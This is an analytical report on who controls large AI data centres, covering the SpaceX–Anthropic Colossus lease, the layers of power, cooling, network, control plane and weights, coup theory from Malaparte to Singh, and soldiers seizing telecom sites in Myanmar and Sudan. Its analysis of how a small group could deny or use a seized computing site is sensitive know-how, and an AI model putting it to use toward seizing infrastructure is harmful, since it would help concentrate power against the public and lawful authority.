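# Physical control points and the obedience of staff and soldiers in the control of AI computing infrastructure

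## What does it take to control a large AI data centre?

An AI data centre is a building or cluster of buildings where companies train and run large AI models. The biggest hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, draw as much electricity as a large city and stand at fixed, publicly known addresses. Several organisations usually share the work of running one: the company that makes the models, the company that operates the machines, a landlord, an electricity utility, network carriers and, in the background, the state whose laws apply. Nobody has much reason to ask who is in charge of a data centre until two parties dispute control of it.

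A deal from May 2026 shows why it is hard to say what control of a data centre takes. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has absorbed his AI company xAI, leased a whole data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic said the site, Colossus 1, has more than 300 megawatts (MW) of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Musk then wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The press release contained no such clause, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, could not tell whether the contract did. Three weeks later, Musk described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that and said SpaceX "might need it back at some point", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease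 with Anthropic*.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the earliest date for giving notice had since moved from August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March for another. By November, the contracts ran to 2029 with a spending ceiling of $120.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). According to the same report, Musk was saying that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite.

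Anthropic uses machines that a rival owns and may be able to reclaim, depending on which document applies and how it is read. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now." S&P Global, the ratings and data company, says the decisive point is the software that administers the machines: "Whoever controls the control plane controls the infrastructure." Different people may control the data centre and that software. Examining each part of a site helps show which claim is right, and for what purposes.

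### The parts of a site

The most important machines in an AI data centre are accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), built for the arithmetic that AI models need. In the newest data centres described in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each rack (a tall cabinet of servers) holds up to 72 accelerators and draws about 140 kilowatts. Fast cables connect the racks so that hundreds of thousands of chips can work on one problem as a single machine.

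The model itself is a file. Its contents, the model weights, are numbers (Microsoft speaks of trillions of them for large training jobs), and training is the process of finding those numbers, in which the chips work through enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights little by little. Inference is what happens afterwards, when the finished model answers a request. Training a leading model takes a great many accelerators working in step. Inference breaks up into separate requests, and a far smaller set of machines can serve them. Colossus 1 has been on both sides of this line. xAI built it to train Musk's own model, Grok, but Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that its mixture of chip types suited that job badly, and that Anthropic is using it for inference. (An analyst whom Roytburg interviewed had a plainer explanation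 for the lease: Grok had too few users to fill the place.)

A model's weights are stored in files that can be copied and taken out of the data centre. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model elsewhere. Shutting down a site therefore interrupts any training there, but it may do little to a finished model that also runs at other sites.

Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat, so a data centre needs cooling as much as it needs power. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* puts accelerator racks at 30 to 250 kilowatts each and notes that racks above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which older data centres cannot supply without rebuilding. Someone who carried off the accelerators would therefore need another building that could power and cool them, and such buildings are uncommon.

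The grid supplies power through a substation next to the site, which lowers the voltage for the buildings. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for the first moments, then generators, usually diesel, take over for as long as the fuel lasts. Some sites also have their own power plants, typically gas turbines, either until the grid connection is ready or as a main supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres using satellite images and permits, notes in its *Methodology* that operators often install enough backup generators to power the whole site at peak demand, but that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity. Microsoft writes that where the grid is reliable enough, it can run the accelerators without on-site generation or batteries.

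A data centre also depends on fibre-optic network links, which bring in data and users' requests and carry out the answers. These links can also connect data centres to each other. Microsoft says it added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year, partly so that one large job can run across several sites. Someone who fully controlled one of those sites might control only part of the computing power used for the job.

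The last part is the control plane, the software administrators use to assign work to machines and grant or withdraw access. In a large commercial cloud, the provider runs it, customers see only part of it, and it may be outside the country where the servers are, as S&P Global points out. A technician at a rack can unplug it, but needs credentials that the control plane accepts to control what it computes.

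### Who holds the parts

Often, no single company owns most of a large AI data centre. *Data Center Boom Threatened by Critical Talent Shortage* relays news reports about a site of roughly 350 MW planned in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8 develops the property, Nvidia holds a 15-year master lease on it, and Lambda installs the chips and sells the computing power to Anthropic. The site also involves a utility and network carriers. Such splits are normal, since most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Outsiders may be unable to name the companies involved, because the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

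Worldwide, though, ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Capacity is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* attributes 72 per cent of the AI compute deployed since 2022 to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at a similar 75 per cent, and the European Union's at less than 5 per cent.

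At the end of November 2026, the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knew of was Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, with 1,246 MW of IT power, which is the capacity of the computing hardware alone, before cooling and other overheads. Next were Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW, and Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The ranking is uncertain, since earlier that month Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The growth is clearer, with the record for a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

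The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in one country, have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they hold 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with an interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Very few people work at a large data centre once it is running. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) gives a range of dozens to a few hundred workers, compared with thousands during construction. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes a million-square-foot data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, where the operator, Digital Realty, employs about 50 people. Including contract guards and customers' technicians, up to 120 people may be in the building at once, and many of its rooms were empty on a weekday. Engineers make rounds to sniff for overheated equipment and feel tubes for cracks, while other staff maintain cabling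 or order parts. Latitude Media lists 73 permanent jobs at a Vantage site of similar size near Reno and about 300 at a $10 billion campus that Meta is building in Indiana.

Companies that run these sites sometimes give much higher numbers, and the counts for Abilene vary widely. Documents that Bloomberg saw in January 2025 promised "at least" 57 full-time employees, as Gizmodo reported. Crusoe, the site's developer, said the same month that it expected more than 100, including operators for a turbine plant, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). In a September fact sheet, Oracle (2025) gave a figure of nearly 1,700, and in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026), an Oracle senior vice president, claims that the number is typically more than a thousand per site. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 57 was a minimum and the 1,700 includes a nearby expansion.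 A company seeking local consent also has a strong incentive to give a high number. For a site of a few hundred megawatts, between fifty and a few hundred employees seems the safest estimate.

The number on duty at any moment is smaller still. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee covers about 40 of them, so staffing one post round the clock takes at least four people. If a permanent staff of 150 is spread evenly across the week, about 35 are on site at any moment.

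### Denial and use

"Control" of a large AI data centre covers two abilities, which different parties can hold once there is a dispute. Denial is the ability to stop the hardware from computing, and use is the ability to make it do the work one wants for as long as one wants. A site runs only while its building, power, cooling, chips, network, control plane and model are all working. Disabling any one of these is therefore enough for denial, whereas use requires keeping all of them working continuously.

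A hypothetical data centre with 300 MW of IT power would cost about $11.4 billion, including $7.8 billion for servers and networking, based on the cost model that Epoch AI uses ($38 billion per gigawatt). It would need 360 to 420 MW at peak, including cooling and losses. At Microsoft's density, it would hold around 2,100 racks and 150,000 accelerators, or somewhat fewer after allowing for the power used by switches and storage. In this example, a property company owns the land and buildings, a cloud operator owns and runs the machines, and an AI developer rents them.

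| Layer | Who can stop it | Whose work keeps it running |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | The landlord under the lease; a court or government; whoever holds the gates | Guards and site managers |
| Outside power | The utility; a regulator with authority over it | The utility's control room and line crews |
| On-site power and cooling | The operator | Electricians, cooling engineers, turbine crews, suppliers of fuel and parts |
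| Accelerators and servers | The operator, as owner | Technicians who replace failed parts; the manufacturer, for spares and software |
| Network links | The carriers; a government with authority over them | The carriers' engineers and the operator's network staff |
| Control plane | The operator's administrators, or a government that can compel them | The same administrators, wherever they sit |
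| Model weights and software | The developer | The developer's engineers and whoever holds the decryption keys |

Anyone in the middle column can deny. A party that wants use needs somebody from every row of the right-hand column, every day.

Running the site requires the holders of all seven rows to cooperate, so stopping it is easier. Suppose the holders decide independently. If each cooperates with probability 0.9, all seven cooperate with probability 0.9⁷, about 48 per cent. A party that wants the site stopped and has only a 30 per cent chance of persuading any given holder will persuade at least one with probability 1 − 0.7⁷, about 92 per cent.

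The independence assumption is false, because people watch what others do before deciding what to do themselves. Some links also have spares. If two carriers serve the site and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that both refuse is 1 per cent, again assuming independence. An owner can buy spares for power and networks. Spares are harder to get for the control plane, where one company's administrators may be the only people with the credentials, or for the weights, unless whoever holds the site is willing to run a different model. Digital Realty told the Journal, in the report that Hindustan Times carried, that its data centres are operational 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. That figure is weak evidence about refusal, because it reflects how the data centres coped with accidents when everybody involved wanted the machines to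 run.

Separating the two abilities resolves the contradiction between Moore and S&P Global. The owner of a data centre can turn the tenant off, which is a great deal of power over a developer with millions of waiting customers. The control plane is special because an administrator can use it to choose what the machines work on and for whom, while a utility can only supply or withhold electricity. But the sentence about the control plane is too strong, because even an administrator with full credentials can't run the machines without power from the substation.

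Denying others the use of a data centre also costs money, and some parties lose more than others. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. At that rate the imagined site would earn close to $600 million a month. An operator that shuts out its tenant loses the rent, which is why an analyst told Roytburg that Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of GPUs sitting idle. A utility that cut off the site's power would lose less than $60 million a month, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that electricity generally costs less than a tenth of an American AI data centre's revenue. Law and habit presumably restrain the utility more than money does. Physical damage can also put a data centre out of use, as Help Net Security recounts of Iran's strikes on Amazon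 data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but then the attacker can't use it either.

### Possession, legal authority and obedience

Identifying who could stop the site, and whose work it needs, does not explain why these people would do as one party asks. Control can rest on possession, legal authority or obedience, which are easily confused. Possession means having one's own people on the site and being able to keep others out. Legal authority comes from a title deed, a lease, a service contract, a licence or a court order. Obedience means that the people whose work the site needs carry out the instruction.

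More than one state may have a claim to legal authority over a data centre. In an example from S&P Global, American legal process can reach a server in Germany that a company headquartered in the United States administers, because jurisdiction depends on who owns and operates the server as well as where it is. An administrator may also remain subject to the law of the country where he lives or holds citizenship.

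Suppose the operator of the imagined site accuses the developer of breaking the contract and orders its staff to cut the developer's access. The developer goes to court and wins an order restoring it. An administrator on the night shift now has two conflicting instructions, and her choice determines what the machines do that night. If she and her colleagues follow the court, the operator controls only physical access to the site. If they follow their employer, the court has to send an officer to enforce its order. The officer can get the doors open, but he almost certainly can't configure a cluster of 150,000 accelerators, so he too needs an administrator who will cooperate.

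Physical possession and legal authority both depend partly on obedience. An employer whose guards ignore orders does not possess the site, and a court judgment has no effect on the machines if nobody enforces it. But both also provide some control that does not depend on the obedience of the people on site. A stolen credential works as well as a legitimately held one, and machines that already have their instructions keep computing whether or not the staff approve. Locks built into the chips would further reduce the control that people on site have. Legal authority also reaches companies far from the dispute, such as a utility or a parts supplier, which may have no loyalty to either side and will simply do what a valid order requires.

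Each person's obedience matters more when the crew is small. With 35 people on duty at the imagined site, a few specialists who stay at home may be enough to halt it before long. Whoever held the site would then have to find others who know the same equipment, and such people are scarce even in peacetime. *Data Center Boom Threatened by Critical Talent Shortage* cites a report in which 90 per cent of data-centre operators called staff shortages a significant obstacle to building or expanding. The article relies on a recruitment firm, which has an interest in that finding, but it also reports that rival companies have recruited away a quarter of data-centre employees.

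## How do small groups seize power, and what does infrastructure add?

In a coup d'état, a few armed people take some buildings, and thousands of soldiers and officials who had no part in the plan must decide whose orders to follow, just as the night-shift administrator must. Political scientists usually define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting leader. *If You'll be my Bodyguard*, a 2023 article in the journal *Armed Forces & Society*, covers 387 such attempts between 1950 and 2017. In about half of them (193), the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days.

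That is a high success rate for groups that are often much smaller than the army around them, and explanations for it differ widely on how much infrastructure matters. The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte thought it was nearly everything. The military strategist Edward Luttwak saw it mainly as a way to keep other soldiers away, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh sees it as a way to change what those soldiers expect.

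### Petrograd, October 1917

In the autumn of 1917, after the fall of the tsar, a Provisional Government under Alexander Kerensky ruled Russia from Petrograd, now St Petersburg. The Bolsheviks overthrew it on 24 and 25 October, by the Russian calendar of the time. Malaparte's *Coup d'Etat* (1931) treats their victory as a technical operation. Kerensky had 20,000 loyal men in the capital and used them mainly to protect palaces, ministries and headquarters. Leon Trotsky, who directed the rising in this account, sent about a thousand workers, soldiers and sailors to the power stations, the telegraph office, the railway stations and the bridges. Engineers, railwaymen and telegraphists went with them because soldiers alone could not have operated what they captured. By that evening, as Malaparte tells it, the ministers still held office in the Winter Palace but controlled nothing outside it.

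Trotsky (1932) replied in a Copenhagen lecture, *In Defence Of October*. He called the book's conversations between himself and Lenin an invention from beginning to end, and asked why successful revolutions are so rare if a few technical recipes are enough. He was hardly a neutral judge, because as a Marxist he needed the rising to be the work of a class, but his question is fair. The invented dialogue also makes the book better evidence for an idea than for what happened in Petrograd.

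Historians still disagree about how many people took part in the October Revolution. Pipes (1991), in *The Russian Revolution*, described it as a coup in which a small minority captured the government. His view of the group's size is close to Malaparte's, but it does not commit him to Malaparte's view of the power stations. Alexander Rabinowitch, a historian of revolutionary Petrograd, rejects the picture of a small conspiracy. He told Steinberg (2017), in *Myths of the October Revolution*, that the Bolsheviks had worked for months to build support in the factories and among the garrison's troops. They also acted in the name of the soviets, the councils of workers and soldiers in which several parties sat. When Lenin called for an immediate seizure of power in mid-September, a majority of his own Central Committee voted to ignore him, and Rabinowitch thinks they were right that it was too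 early. Since the power stations were as easy to find in September as in October, the difference was presumably that fewer soldiers would come out to defend the government by October.

Malaparte's own story supports this reading more than he seems to have noticed. He lists the telephone and telegraph exchanges among the places Kerensky garrisoned, so the government had not simply overlooked the technical services. The main power station was unguarded, however. For five days its manager had wanted a guard, and when three revolutionary sailors arrived he asked whether they were the men he had requested. More important, Malaparte has Trotsky explain that he delayed the attack on the Winter Palace until he was convinced that the garrison would not rescue the government. Even though the insurgents held the electricity supply, the delegates to the national congress of soviets would not believe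 in the victory until they heard that the ministers were prisoners.

The government's guards may have been unreliable before anyone took a building. In *Year One of the Russian Revolution*, Serge describes Trotsky walking out of an official assembly on 6 October past the sailors guarding the hall, who gestured with their bayonets and asked him when they could use them. Serge later joined the Bolsheviks, and the scene is so neat that it may be embellished. An eyewitness account of the following days, republished by Standard Ebooks, shows that seizing a building did little by itself to decide the outcome. Officer cadets seized the Telegraph Agency at dawn and lost it in bloody fighting, while sailors besieged the telephone station from behind barrels and boxes.

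So losing the technical services probably did cripple Kerensky's government, but a thousand men could take and keep those services only because most of the garrison let them.

### Keeping the rest of the army at home

In *Coup d'État*, a revised edition of his 1968 handbook, Luttwak (2016) argues that a coup depends mainly on most of the army doing nothing. In his view, plotters need only a few units to act, but all the others must stay where they are until the new government looks established, because even one loyal formation may arrive in time to defeat the coup.

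*If You'll be my Bodyguard* summarises Luttwak's scheme, in which each strategic point in the capital has a use. Luttwak wants the plotters to seize the leader first, while they still have surprise, because a captive leader cannot rally anyone and may be forced to tell loyal troops to stand down. Broadcasting stations connect the government to its supporters, and whoever holds them can speak to the country. Bridges and main junctions determine who can move through the city. An airport matters because reinforcements might land there, and a parliament because it is a symbol and may have politicians inside. The list consists mostly of ways to delay or discourage people, and it omits the electricity works, which were so important to Malaparte.

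Luttwak also holds that the government's surrender depends on whether the plotters convince loyal forces that the coup is unstoppable. Soldiers who give up because resistance looks hopeless have changed their estimate of who will win, rather than lost a battle. Luttwak therefore doesn't fit neatly where *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), following Singh, places him, among those who see a coup as a battle that the more skilful side wins through speed and secrecy.

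### Coups as coordination games

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) makes that estimate the whole explanation. In a coordination game, each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Singh argues that officers facing a coup are in such a game because they mostly care about ending up on the same side as everyone else. They belong to one army, and a split could mean civil war.

He supports this with a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of seven Ghanaian episodes and one Soviet one. In Ghana he interviewed officers from both sides. Orbach reports that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they backed, and that they chose the likely winner out of concern for their own interests and their soldiers' safety. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that this helps explain why coups kill so few people,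 since officers do not want their soldiers to die for a lost cause.

Singh found that coups led by generals are the most likely to succeed, followed by those led by middle-ranking officers and then those led from the lowest ranks. This fits his explanation that a general can use his connections and authority to make the outcome look settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". But Sutton (2016), in a review of Singh's book that is also titled *Seizing Power*, objects that generals may win simply because they command more force. The statistics cannot easily separate the two explanations, because promotion brings both credibility and more troops. The interviews are better evidence for Singh's mechanism, although they come from one country.

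To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a unit (a body of people under one local command, such as a battalion) gains 1 if it backs the winning side, loses 3 if it backs the losing side, and gets 0 if it sits out. Let *p* be the probability that its commander assigns to the coup's success.

- Joining the coup is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75.
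- Resisting it is worth (1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 1 − 4*p*, which is above zero only if *p* is below 0.25.

The commander does best to wait when the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. The range is wide because the penalty for backing the loser is so large. If the penalty were only 1, both thresholds would be 0.5 and almost nobody would wait.

Suppose there are ten units in the capital. The plotters command two, and the other eight commanders put the coup's chances at between 0.35 and 0.55. All eight stay in barracks, so only the plotters' units are on the streets. This illustrates Luttwak's argument that plotters don't need the other units to join. In this example, they need only that no commander's estimate falls below 0.25. Their position is fragile, however, because one piece of bad news could push several estimates below that threshold.

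Now somebody announces on national radio that the whole army supports the coup. Each commander considers how likely he would be to hear this if the coup were winning, and how likely if it were failing. If he puts these chances at 90 per cent and 10 per cent, the announcement should multiply his odds that the coup will succeed by nine. If he puts the second chance at 45 per cent instead, it should only double them.

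| Commander's estimate before the broadcast | After a credible broadcast (odds × 9) | After a doubtful broadcast (odds × 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.83: joins | 0.52: waits |
| 0.45 | 0.88: joins | 0.62: waits |
| 0.55 | 0.92: joins | 0.71: waits |

All eight units join at once if the broadcast is credible and none join if it is doubtful, although the army's weapons and opinions are the same in both cases. A private telephone call could have raised one commander's estimate just as much at first. But he would know that the others had not heard it and that his unit would be only the third of ten to join, so he would have good reason to lower his estimate again. With a broadcast, every commander knows that the others are listening. Each can therefore expect the rest to join, and the commanders make the announcement true by believing it and joining.

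The government can do this too. If the president broadcasts a statement an hour later, before anyone has moved, and the commanders give it equal weight in the other direction, all eight return to their original estimates and keep waiting. If he had spoken first and nobody had contradicted him, even the commander whose estimate was 0.55 would have lowered it to about 0.12, and all eight units would have come out against the coup.

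The example leaves out any preference about who should rule. Orbach thinks Singh is too quick to leave this out, and cites two cases from outside Singh's period. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to consider joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the uprising, and no one important could support it any longer. In July 1944, the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler kept claiming that the whole army was with them, but the claim was no longer believable once people knew he had survived.

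A commander's preferences also affect the calculation. If he regards the coup as treason, joining might be worth 1 less to him whatever the outcome, or 4*p* − 4. That is never above zero, so no broadcast can give him a reason to join. Singh's result may hold best in armies where few officers feel this strongly about either side, and Ghana's army may have been one of them.

Even a Ghanaian case, the 1967 coup attempt, does not fit Singh's theory easily. The plotters gained control of outgoing messages and left senior officers too confused to oppose them, but loyal mid-ranking officers then arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge calls it odd that Singh cites this case as support, and the objection seems right, since those officers acted against a coup that appeared to be winning.

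### Moscow 1991 and Turkey 2016

Two failed coups test these accounts in countries with more than one channel of communication. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, the country's reformist president. The Strategy Bridge notes that all the high-level officers supported the plotters. If coups are battles, the plotters should have won, and Singh's finding about rank also suggests that they would. They isolated Gorbachev at his holiday residence in Crimea but left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, free in Moscow.

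Neither side could silence the other. Yeltsin's people used the open channels to spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. According to Singh's analysis, as Orbach recounts it, much of this was misinformation, but it influenced the plotters as well as the public. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and called off the assault on the parliament building at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards. It remains uncertain how many units would have refused an order to attack, but this hardly affected the outcome, because the plotters acted on the refusal they expected.

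In Turkey in July 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster TRT, the news channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*, and announced on television that they were in charge. Singh holds that past coups make new ones more believable, so Turkey's history should have helped them. Esen's *Civil Military Relations in Turkey* counts earlier interventions in 1960, 1962, 1963, 1971, 1980 and 1997. The first, led by junior officers, had given later plotters a template.

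But the soldiers had not caught President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the mobile and internet networks were still working, so he could speak to the country through an iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, all the major opposition parties condemned the coup, and most of the armed forces never joined it. Orbach gives civilians much of the credit for the coup's failure, which counts against Singh's view that street protest does not stop coups.

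The Turkish plotters' broadcast was the doubtful kind described in the example. A captured television station used to be good evidence that a coup was winning, because a functioning government would have kept it or taken it back. It is much weaker evidence once anyone with a telephone can hear the president. Luttwak's revised edition takes account of this change. A *Times Literary Supplement* review on the publisher's page mentions his remark that plotters in the internet age must control more than the central television station. Orbach goes further and thinks a monopoly of information is next to impossible in a modern country. Both points are compatible with the coordination theory, but the installations that can shift everyone's expectations together have changed, and there may no longer be any.

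### The leader as a strategic point

Yeltsin and Erdoğan both remained free to speak against the coups, and the article in *Armed Forces & Society* suggests that this was a serious mistake by the plotters. It records what happened to the leader in each of the 387 attempts. With other factors held at their median values, a coup succeeds about 84 per cent of the time if it captures the leader and about 25 per cent of the time if it does not. Some of that gap may arise because well-organised plotters are more likely both to catch the leader and to win. The statistical model includes whether a general led the attempt, but it has no direct measure of competence.

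One case comes close to showing what happens when rebels seize the infrastructure but not the leader. In Saigon in November 1960, rebel officers seized the broadcasting stations, occupied the army headquarters and closed the airport. They did not capture President Ngo Dinh Diem, because his guard held the palace while his staff called for help from two divisions outside the city. The divisions came, and the coup failed even though the rebels held most of the standard targets. Sheikh Mujib of Bangladesh, by contrast, had no presidential guard in 1975, though he had built up a militia of 30,000 to offset the army. A small squad killed him in his house while other rebels besieged the militia in its stations.

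Both leaders were counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed forces under separate command so that none can seize power alone. De Bruin, in *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, finds that coups succeed less often against rulers who do this. The Saigon and Dhaka cases suggest that the extra force's location matters, and the article's estimates are consistent with this. A presidential guard lowers the chance that plotters capture the leader from about 56 to 28 per cent. Once the model accounts for whether the leader is captured, the number of separate forces has no clear effect on whether the coup succeeds.

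These figures leave out coups that the presidential guard helped to plan, such as the one in Niger in July 2023. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had led the guard since 2011, detained President Mohamed Bazoum in his residence, which stood inside the guard's base. This location made the guard the force best placed both to protect the president and to detain him. Bazoum had cut the guard from 2,000 to about 700 and was reportedly about to retire Tchiani, according to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023).

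### From the radio station to the data centre

A radio station is useful to plotters because everybody can hear who holds it. A data centre has no such audience, and although soldiers at its gates may indicate the strength of whoever sent them, soldiers at other public places would do the same. Capturing a data centre matters only if using its machines, or denying them to others, changes what other people can do or what they expect to happen.

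Denying others the use of a computing site could change what they can do if a government's own communications or records ran there. The site would then resemble the Petrograd telegraph office. (Soldiers can be sent to servers for other reasons, as they were at South Korea's election commission in 2024.) Denial would do much less against a finished AI model with copies elsewhere. Stopping a training run may destroy weeks of work, but coups are usually over in hours or days, and the loss gives a battalion commander no reason to change his mind in that time. In a dispute that lasted months, compute could affect expectations more directly. Customers, investors and allied governments might start to treat whoever held most of it as the eventual winner, and their support could help that side win.

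The people who run the site also face a coordination game. Electricians, network engineers and administrators must each guess who will be in charge next month, and they may suffer badly if they back the wrong side. Their hesitation is no problem for a captor who only wants to deny others the site. Like the plotters in the capital, he only needs nobody to intervene, so in the invented numbers it is enough that every estimate of his chances stays above 0.25. A captor who wants to use the site needs the staff to work for him, and for that their estimates must be above 0.75. At an estimate of 0.5, a commander who stays in barracks helps the captor, while an administrator who stays at home stops him from using the site, unless AI can do her job. Civil servants helped to stop the Kapp Putsch in Berlin in 1920 in much the same way.

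A specialist's threshold for cooperating may be lower than the commander's, since she probably risks her job while he risks execution. If her loss from backing the losing side is 1 instead of 3, she will work for the captor once she puts his chance of winning above 0.5. The captor still has to look like the probable winner to every specialist the site cannot run without.

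## What happened when soldiers took over networks and servers?

The closest precedents for the armed seizure of an AI data centre involve telephone companies, internet providers and an election commission. In four cases since 2021, soldiers or paramilitaries entered buildings that housed network equipment or servers and confronted the staff who ran them. They wanted to cut off communications in Myanmar, gain leverage in Sudan, redirect a network in Kherson and get access to data in South Korea.

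### Myanmar, February 2021

On the night it seized power, 1 February 2021, Myanmar's army sent soldiers with rifles and wire cutters to data centres in Yangon and other cities, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald as *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters*. The soldiers ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and cut wires without knowing what the wires did. Employees at three firms had photographs of severed cables, according to Reuters' *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021). At one data centre where the staff resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors.

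The soldiers' immediate aim was to cut off internet access, and they partly succeeded within hours. NetBlocks (2021), which monitors internet connectivity, recorded the first disruption at about 3 a.m. Connectivity had fallen to half its usual level by 8 a.m. and recovered to 75 per cent by midday. Providers went down at different times and to different degrees, which suggests that the country had no single kill switch, according to the Internet Society's *National shutdown*.

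Later shutdowns, which the army ordered the companies to carry out, cut connectivity much further. It fell to 16 per cent on 6 February, although power cuts may have contributed. From 15 February, the companies shut down nearly everything each night for 72 nights, usually from 1 a.m. until morning, leaving connectivity at about 14 per cent. On the fourth night, NetBlocks saw signs that some operators were switching off later than the army had told them to, but the shutdown was still almost total. An industry source told Reuters that firms obeyed because soldiers could otherwise "just come in with guns and cut the wires."

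These nightly shutdowns needed more cooperation than the raids did, because the army wanted the country back online at nine each morning and soldiers couldn't restore service if they had cut the cables. Even temporary outages stopped international bank transactions and threatened the army's own businesses. In late April, the army began ordering operators to unblock some services, starting with the apps of local banks.

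The army also wanted to use the networks to watch its opponents. Before the coup, the authorities had ordered operators to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls and read messages without asking them. Some interception was under way by May 2021, according to two of Reuters' sources. But Telenor, a Norwegian company with 18 million customers in Myanmar, refused to activate the equipment. In June the telecoms regulator told all mobile operators' executives that they needed permission to leave the country until the interception system was active, according to Myanmar Now's *Norwegian govt called on to intervene as junta stops Telenor execs*. Telenor agreed in July to sell its Myanmar business, and said in February 2022 that it still had not activated the equipment.

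This refusal was limited in both scope and time. A class action in Norway alleges that Telenor's subsidiary gave the junta phone data on more than 1,200 people (Hallam, 2026, *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data*). Telenor answers that the law required it to provide traffic data and that its local employees could have faced prison, torture or death. The company could also refuse to activate the equipment only while it owned the network, and the network's buyers were expected to comply.

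In February 2021, experts thought that Myanmar could take years to build a full system of online censorship and would probably need help from Beijing or Moscow, even though thousands of its officers had studied information technology in Russia. Leaked files suggest that the experts were right. According to Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China’s Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* (2025), the Chinese company Geedge supplied hardware, software, training and support, and 13 telecoms companies, including Telenor's former subsidiary, help keep the system running, which covers 33.4 million internet users. The equipment sits in 26 data centres and the junta manages it centrally, according to a summary of the same files in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*.

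### Sudan, February 2024

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been fighting Sudan's army since 15 April 2023. From the first day, they controlled the part of Khartoum where the three main telecom operators, Zain, Sudani and MTN, had their data centres. For months they let the technicians keep working. Lanfranchi, Yassien and Elmurtada (2024), in *Internet Lifeline Sudan*, note that the country's main data centre ran without disruption in a conflict area, and suggest both sides may have wanted the service for their own use.

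Cloudflare's *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary* (2024) records a loss of traffic in Sudan at MTN and at Sudani's parent company, Sudatel, on 2 February 2024, and at Zain on 7 February. Almost 30 million people lost telephone and internet service for several weeks.

Accounts of what happened inside the buildings differ. An advocacy statement carried by allAfrica (2024) says that RSF soldiers ordered engineers at gunpoint to cut the service and brought their own technicians to make sure it was cut. Zain's chief executive, al-Fateh Erwa, said of the company's site in southern Khartoum, "They simply switched off the generators," according to Sudan Tribune's *RSF shut down Sudan’s telecoms network* (2024). A coalition of digital-rights groups, in a statement published by Global Voices (2024), accused the RSF of sabotaging Zain's equipment and threatening to destroy more.

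Several of these accounts may be true of different sites, but none comes from a neutral witness. The statement on allAfrica also dates the complete blackout to 4 February, when Zain's network still had traffic. The RSF denied the accusations. In Radio Dabanga's *RSF denies being behind communication blackout in Sudan*, an adviser to the RSF's commander argued that the force had held the sites since the war began and would have cut the service then if it had wanted to. This is not a strong defence, because the motive that most reports give the RSF arose later, when Darfur went offline.

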